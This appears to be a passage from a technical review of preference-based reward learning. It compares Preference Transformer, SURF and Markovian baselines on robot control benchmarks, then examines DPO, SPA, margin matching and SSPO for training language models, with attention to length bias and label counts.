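Some of this disagreement came from the written instructions, which told the teacher to mark down an ant that had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant. So the comparison is between a benchmark's reward and a more careful set of rules, applied by researchers who knew the tasks well. They avoided crowd workers because their answers can be noisy. Even so, the result weakens conclusions drawn from scripts alone, including SURF's, because the method that learns best from a script may not learn best from people.

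### Regret as a rival explanation

People may also judge a clip by the quality of the decisions in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that preferences depend on *regret*, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Their model keeps the logistic formula but replaces the reward with the optimal advantage:

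$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t A^*(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t A^*(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t A^*(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

$A^*(s,a)$ is the negative of the future reward an agent gives up by taking action $a$ in state $s$, even if it acts perfectly afterwards. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

In one grid example, an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2, so the usual formula gives each clip a 0.5 chance of being preferred. But each step away wastes two steps, itself and the one needed to undo it. The total regret is therefore 4 for the wrong direction and 0 for the right one, and the regret model gives the better clip a 0.98 chance.

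In tests with human preferences, Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's choices better than summed reward did and led to better learned rewards. They left deep networks to future work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examined what happens if people judge by regret but the reward model, as in existing methods, is based on summed reward. The model then learns something like the advantage, which the agent uses as a reward.

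The regret model explains the AntMaze disagreements well without using history or importance weights. The robot's posture and direction of travel are part of its current state, and a flipped ant has poor prospects even when it is close to the goal. So those examples don't show that human judgement is non-Markovian. The double backflip is better evidence for that. Kim and colleagues thought combining the two models would be interesting, but noted that Knox and colleagues' method relied on several assumptions and simple grid worlds.

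### Labelling time and the claimed saving

Kim and colleagues report that labelling took at most ten minutes per dataset, except for the large AntMaze and "medium-expert" locomotion datasets, which took one to two hours. Large AntMaze used 1,000 queries, so each answer took about four to seven seconds, close to the pace of the 2017 contractors. At that pace, answering 1,000 queries would take longer than SURF's "few human minutes".

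The other reported times are hard to believe. The medium-expert datasets had 100 queries, so one to two hours would mean 36 to 72 seconds per query. The medium-replay datasets had 500, so ten minutes would mean 1.2 seconds per query, less than the length of a clip. The paper may have swapped the two times, although one kind of Robosuite dataset also had 500 queries and supposedly took no more than ten minutes.

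The evidence that Preference Transformer saves feedback is indirect. Kim and colleagues trained every reward model on the same preference labels and never varied the number of labels. Preference Transformer's better results suggest that fewer labels would be enough, but they don't show how many fewer. In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the method still needs hundreds of human labels, and tried to transfer labels from one task to another instead.

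An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, varied the number of labels on the two Hopper datasets. Their method trains a network to predict the teacher's choice and uses it to label unjudged pairs, much as SURF does but with no confidence threshold. It then moves the policy towards the actions in the preferred clips, without using a reward model. It scored higher on average than Preference Transformer at every number of labels they tried. With 200 labels on Hopper medium-replay, Preference Transformer produced an agent that stood still.

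### Re-tests and simpler models

An and colleagues ran Preference Transformer's official code five times per dataset. Hejna and Sadigh copied Preference Transformer's published scores but built their own Markovian reward model. They tuned it carefully and trained it on cropped clips, an idea from SURF. The table covers the four locomotion datasets with human labels.

| Dataset | Markovian, original | Markovian, tuned | Preference Transformer, original | Preference Transformer, re-run |
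|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.6 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 59.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 57.8 | 103.0 | 69.0 | 67.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 72.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108.3 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 109.8 |
| Average | 62.4 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 70.2 |

The re-run by An and colleagues is a slightly unfair comparison on Walker2d medium-replay, because they used only 100 of the 500 labels. On Hopper medium-replay they used all 500, and the score still fell by 25 points and varied widely between runs.

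Tuning and cropping raised the Markovian model's average by 25 points, more than Preference Transformer's 21-point lead over the original version. The tuned model also averaged 79.7 on Robosuite, against 74.7 for Preference Transformer. Across both groups, it beat Preference Transformer's published score on five of eight datasets, with about an eighth as many parameters. This suggests that the original baseline was weak, and that its weakness accounted for most of Preference Transformer's advantage on locomotion and Robosuite. It doesn't show that the simpler model is better, because Hejna and Sadigh didn't give Preference Transformer the same tuning. Their main proposal, which has no separate reward model, did about as well as their tuned baseline on most tasks.

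Later comparisons gave similar results. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a simple network with a transformer as the reward model on nine locomotion datasets. The simple network averaged 55.3 and the transformer 54.3, compared with 78.3 for the true reward. Researchers still use transformer reward models, though. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses a newer one, PrefMMT, as its main baseline. PrefMMT processes states and actions separately before combining them.

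Neither An and colleagues nor Hejna and Sadigh re-tested AntMaze, where Preference Transformer's lead was largest. But *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Preference Transformer performs poorly in the larger mazes. In the original results, it had already scored only 19.6 on one large-maze dataset, compared with 44.4 for the true reward.

### How much the reward matters in these datasets

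A high score is good evidence for a learned reward only if a bad reward would have produced a low score. Daniel Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether it would by replacing every reward in a dataset with the same number. On Hopper medium-replay, one common algorithm scored 1,046 with the true reward and 1,127 with the constant one. On Hopper medium-expert, it scored 623 with the true reward and 616 with the constant one.

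Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that agents can do well even when the reward is zero, random or the negative of the true one. Offline algorithms avoid behaviour missing from the recordings. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so an agent that tries to stay within recorded behaviour for as long as possible has to stay upright, whatever its reward.

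This explanation works less well for the medium-replay datasets, whose recordings are more varied. Li and colleagues found that policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse there. Kim and colleagues' results also show that the reward matters on Hopper medium-replay, where IQL scored from 11.6 to 84.5 depending on the reward model. Walker2d medium-expert is close to useless for comparing rewards, because IQL scored between 107 and 111 with all three learned rewards and the true one.

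The missing control is IQL trained with a constant reward on the full recordings. Li and colleagues ran a similar test, but they removed the final moments of each fall before training with wrong rewards. That removal alone made IQL perform much worse. On Hopper medium-replay, with those moments removed, IQL kept the robot going for an average of 101 steps with the true reward and 223 with a reward of zero.

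AntMaze has a different fault, which led An and colleagues to leave it out. Its recordings come from ants heading for randomly chosen goals, but the test always uses one fixed goal. When they made the test goals random too, IQL's average score with the true reward fell from 61 to 7. The fault affects every reward model, so it doesn't explain why Preference Transformer beat the others, but it makes a high AntMaze score weak evidence that an agent can find its way to a goal.

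Other tasks separate good rewards from bad ones more clearly. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used the DeepMind Control Suite's Walker on tasks including running and flipping. A reward learned with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gave scores that clustered towards the middle of the range, and agents trained on it earned much less reward than agents trained on the true one.

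## From robots to language models, 2024 to 2026

Developers train reward models for chatbots with the same loss used in teaching robots to walk. A judge compares two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips of a robot. The reward model usually gives the whole answer one score, rather than adding up scores for each moment.

The two fields also share sources and authors. *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites PEBBLE and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues when introducing learning from preferences. Shin and Kimin Lee are co-authors, but Abbeel is not. The paper cites neither SURF nor Preference Transformer, so SPA looks more like a similar idea from some of the same people than an extension of the robot work.

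Common origins do not show that the robot papers influenced any deployed chatbot. When Preference Transformer appeared in 2023, Kim and colleagues could already cite successful language-model work from 2020 onwards, most of it older than SURF. They also explained how their method differed from language reward models, which also need a transformer because text makes little sense without its context. Preference Transformer introduced a formula for preferences that uses importance weights, and applied it to control tasks.

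Reducing the number of comparisons may be worth more in language than in robotics. The 2017 contractors took a few seconds per query, but Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* that an expert's comparison of two answers takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs $10 to $30. At those prices, 60,000 comparisons would cost at least $600,000, and 2,000 at least $20,000.

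### DPO: a language model as its own reward model

SPA relies on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Ordinary RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model before preference training. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. For any given reward, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

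$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An answer therefore has a high reward if the trained model makes it much more likely than the reference model does. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and comparisons depend only on differences, so it cancels:

$$P[y_1 \succ y_2] = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right)$$

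where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. DPO adjusts the language model directly so that this probability is high for the answers the judge chose. It needs no separate reward model, because the trained model's own probabilities imply a reward.

### How SPA labels its own answers

Kim and colleagues used that implied reward to label new pairs. Their main experiments began with Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, after ordinary training on example dialogues. SPA then works as follows:

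1. DPO trains the model on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of a dataset called UltraFeedback.
2. The model writes two answers to each prompt in a new batch.
3. It labels one answer in each pair as better, using the formula above. The numerator is the current model, and the reference is the model from before step 1.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with softened labels for the least confident 10%. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat with new prompts.

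SPA runs three rounds, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. Suppose the log-ratios of two answers are 12 and 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability that the first is better is $\sigma(1.2 - 0.5)$, or 0.67, so SPA labels it the winner. A log-ratio of 12 means that the current model assigns the answer a probability about 160,000 times as high as the original model did, but over an answer of 300 tokens (words or parts of words) this is an average increase of only 4% per token.

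SURF would have discarded this pair because its usual threshold of 99% would require the two log-ratios to differ by at least 46, and here they differ by 7. SPA keeps every pair but lowers the target for doubtful ones from 100% to 90%. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.55, the gradient that widens the gap between the answers has a weight of 0.45 with a normal label and 0.35 with a softened one, so doubtful labels keep most of their usual influence.

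SPA identifies doubtful pairs by extrapolating from the model in training, which began the round as a copy of the model that made the labels. It takes the difference between the current model's outputs and those of the previous round's model, and adds a fraction of it to the current outputs (a half in the first round, then a quarter, then an eighth). This imitates a model that has trained further in the same direction. It provides little independent check on the labels, since any error that both models share will remain after the extrapolation.

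### SPA's scores and the effect of length

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model answers 805 prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own. The win rate is GPT-4 Turbo's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer. Longer answers tend to get higher win rates. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

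They therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from which model wrote the answer, how the answers differ in length, and how hard the prompt is. Setting the length term to zero gives a corrected win rate. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Win rate (%) | Corrected for length (%) |
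|---|---|---|
| Example dialogues only | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| DPO, 2,000 labels | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| SPA, 2,000 labels | 21.1 | 15.4 |
| DPO, all UltraFeedback labels (Zephyr) | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| Self-generated answers, labelled by PairRM | 9.5 | 11.9 |

SPA beats DPO by 13 points before the correction and 6 after it. The average answer grew from 901 characters before preference training to 1,802 with DPO and 2,749 after SPA's second round, even though Kim and colleagues capped the self-generated training answers at 300 tokens. The third round raised the raw win rate from 19.9% to 21.1% but lowered the corrected one from 16.2% to 15.4%.

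Some of the remaining 6 points may come from length. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, asking for more detail raised the corrected score of Claude 2.1 by 5 points but did not raise the score of Mixtral, another model from the makers of Mistral-7B. More detail can also improve an answer, so the effect is not necessarily all padding.

On LLaMA-3-8B, a stronger starting model, SPA's advantage over DPO almost disappeared after the correction. SPA's raw win rate was 34.8%, against 25.4% for DPO, but the corrected rates were 25.0% and 24.2%. On the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, SPA's corrected advantage was 1.1 points.

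Most of SPA's improvement came from the extra answers, and little came from its treatment of doubtful labels. Without softening the doubtful labels, the corrected win rate on Mistral-7B was 14.4%. Softening these labels raised it to 14.7%, and choosing the doubtful pairs by extrapolation raised it further to 15.4%. When Kim and colleagues repeated two rounds of SPA with three different samples of 2,000 labels, the corrected win rate ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%, so a one-point improvement in a single run is weak evidence of a real effect.

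The choice of reference model in step 3 mattered more. The model scored 10.6% after round one. A second round of labelling raised this to 15.1% with the original model as the reference, 13.7% with the previous round's model, and 12.8% with no reference.

They also tried SPA without seed labels. The current model was a version of Mistral-7B that its makers had already trained to follow instructions, and the reference was the same model before that training. The corrected win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. This required no new preference labels, but it still relied on the instruction training, because the difference between the two models reflects what that training taught.

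### Was it the labels or the extra answers?

SPA's main claim is that training with 3.3% of the labels gave better results than training with all of them. The baseline was *Zephyr*, a recipe from Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) that runs DPO on the whole of UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues retrained it from the same starting model as SPA, which was fair. But Zephyr trains on a fixed set of answers by other models, while SPA's model generated and labelled 116,000 new answers in extra rounds. The test therefore can't separate the effect of fewer labels from the effect of the extra rounds. To separate them, Kim and colleagues would have had to give the model trained on all the labels the same rounds.

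Kim and colleagues also compared SPA with PairRM, a ready-made reward model trained on about 500,000 comparisons. PairRM labelled pairs of answers that the language model had generated over several rounds. After correction, SPA scored 3.5 points higher. The researchers suggest that PairRM becomes less reliable as the model's answers drift away from those PairRM was trained on, while SPA's judge changes along with the answers.

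*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Shin's group, reported a smaller gap, with corrected scores of 14.2% for SPA and 13.1% for PairRM. In this comparison, the PairRM version also started from a model trained on the seed labels, and SPA ran without softening. The smaller gap suggests that the seed training explained part of SPA's original lead.

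The best evidence that SPA needs fewer labels comes from experiments that varied their number. After two rounds, SPA reached a corrected win rate of 12.4% with 1.7% of the labels (about 1,000), while DPO alone reached 11.4% with 10% (about 6,000). SPA therefore used roughly one-sixth as many labels, but it needed much more computing. Generating and labelling responses to 10,000 prompts, then training on them, took five to six hours on four graphics processors.

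### GPT-4 as teacher and examiner

SPA's seed labels came from GPT-4, although the paper repeatedly describes them as human. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the source dataset, *UltraFeedback*, by collecting about 64,000 prompts and having four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and these scores determine which answer in a pair counts as better.

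GPT-4 can reasonably stand in for a person on this kind of question. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, allowing ties. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, while the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time.

But a version of GPT-4 also judged the results, so training and evaluation shared a standard, which was also the problem in the robot experiments with scripted teachers. A model can score well by learning GPT-4's preferences, including any that people do not share. The correlation with Chatbot Arena is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns the ranking of many different models. It doesn't show that people would notice a difference of a few points between two versions of Mistral-7B.

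### How much better is the better answer?

Treating every preference as certain creates the problem of overconfidence that STAR later tackled in robotics. In the same year as SPA, Shin and Lee co-wrote another remedy. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, set the target for each pair according to how much better the preferred answer is:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, m(y_w, y_l)\big)$$

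The margin $m$ is the difference between the two answers' scores, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the target approaches 100% as $m$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a one-point lead gives a target of 62% and a six-point lead gives 95%. Training stops widening the gap between the implied rewards once it reaches $\gamma m$.

On UltraFeedback, the gain was small. Gemma-7B, an open Google model, scored 7.53 with margins and 7.40 with ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks conversations out of 10. On SHP, a dataset based on people's votes for Reddit answers, the scores were 7.23 and 6.49. The model had scored 6.84 before preference training, so ordinary DPO on these noisy votes made it worse, while adding margins improved it. The method takes more information from each comparison rather than reducing the number of comparisons, and it requires recorded scores as well as choices.

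The same experiments help compare discarding unsure pairs, as SURF does, with softening their labels, as SPA does. Removing pairs with small margins from UltraFeedback lowered DPO's MT-Bench score to between 6.93 and 7.07, while removing them from SHP helped. Softening every UltraFeedback label equally gave 7.12, also below plain DPO. Removing only the 6% of pairs with tied scores did more harm than removing 65% of the data, so these differences are probably quite noisy. The labels also came from GPT-4 or Reddit users, so discarding could still be better for labels that a model makes itself, where a low margin may signal an error.

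### Drift over rounds of self-training

The growing length of SPA's answers is one symptom of a wider problem. A model that slightly favours some quality in its answers will label answers with that quality as better, train on those labels and favour the quality more strongly in the next round. Kim, Yoon and colleagues, who include Shin but not Kimin Lee, tried to stop this with Preference Feature Preservation.

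GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, first infers the likely reason the preferred answer won in each of 10,000 seed pairs. It chooses one of five features in each of five areas: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The style feature might be clarity or conciseness, for example. Classifiers learn to predict the features that suit a new prompt, and the program adjusts their predictions so that each feature stays as common as it was in the seed data. GPT-4o turns the chosen features into written instructions for the model, which answers each prompt under two versions of them. SPA's formula then picks the preferred answer.

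After four rounds of 5,000 prompts, the corrected win rate was 15.2% with feature preservation and 14.2% with SPA. Answers with feature preservation were less than half as long, averaging 1,187 characters against 2,412. Kim and colleagues also tested whether each model's implied preferences agreed with human judgements about pairs of answers. With feature preservation, accuracy rose from 47% to 73% on harmlessness and from 63% to 81% on honesty, while with SPA both fell over successive rounds.

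That decline is a serious weakness in SPA that a win rate for helpful answers would not reveal. The seed data may be part of the cause, since Cui and colleagues made no special effort to include safety-oriented conversations in UltraFeedback. Self-training can spread only the preferences in the seed labels. The drawback of the remedy is that it relies on a much stronger model to interpret the labels and write the instructions, which SPA had avoided.

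### A rival with 611 labels

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization* (SSPO), published at ICLR 2026 by a group mostly at Yonsei University in Seoul, takes single unlabelled answers from an existing dataset and labels each one as good or bad. SPA instead compares two new answers to the same prompt.

Its score for an answer is the language model's average log-probability per token, times a constant. During training, the program finds the score threshold that separates winners from losers in the labelled pairs with the fewest expected errors. Unlabelled answers above the threshold count as winners, and those below it as losers. Training relies mainly on the labelled pairs at first and gradually gives more weight to the unlabelled answers.

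Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold separating all winners from all losers exists with high probability, but only if the two groups' scores are far enough apart. For the theorem to guarantee a 95% probability with 611 pairs, the groups' average scores must be about nine standard deviations apart, assuming both groups have equal variance. The scores they plot overlap heavily early in training, so the experiments are a better reason to trust the method than the theorem is.

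With 611 labels (1% of UltraFeedback) and 20,786 unlabelled answers, SSPO reached a corrected win rate of 26.7% on Mistral-7B. SPA reached 18.2% in the same test, and 19.1% with ten times as many labels. These runs began from a newer version of Mistral-7B, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table above. On LLaMA-3-8B with 1% of the labels, SSPO scored 14.8% and SPA 13.4%, while SSRM, an earlier method that also assigns pseudo-labels, scored 14.9%.

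Part of SSPO's large lead on Mistral-7B may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from better use of the labels. Its unlabelled answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that ChatGPT wrote, while SPA had only answers from the model in training. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the SSPO-trained model's instructions for sewing on a button follow the layout of a similar UltraChat answer, with a list of materials and then numbered steps.
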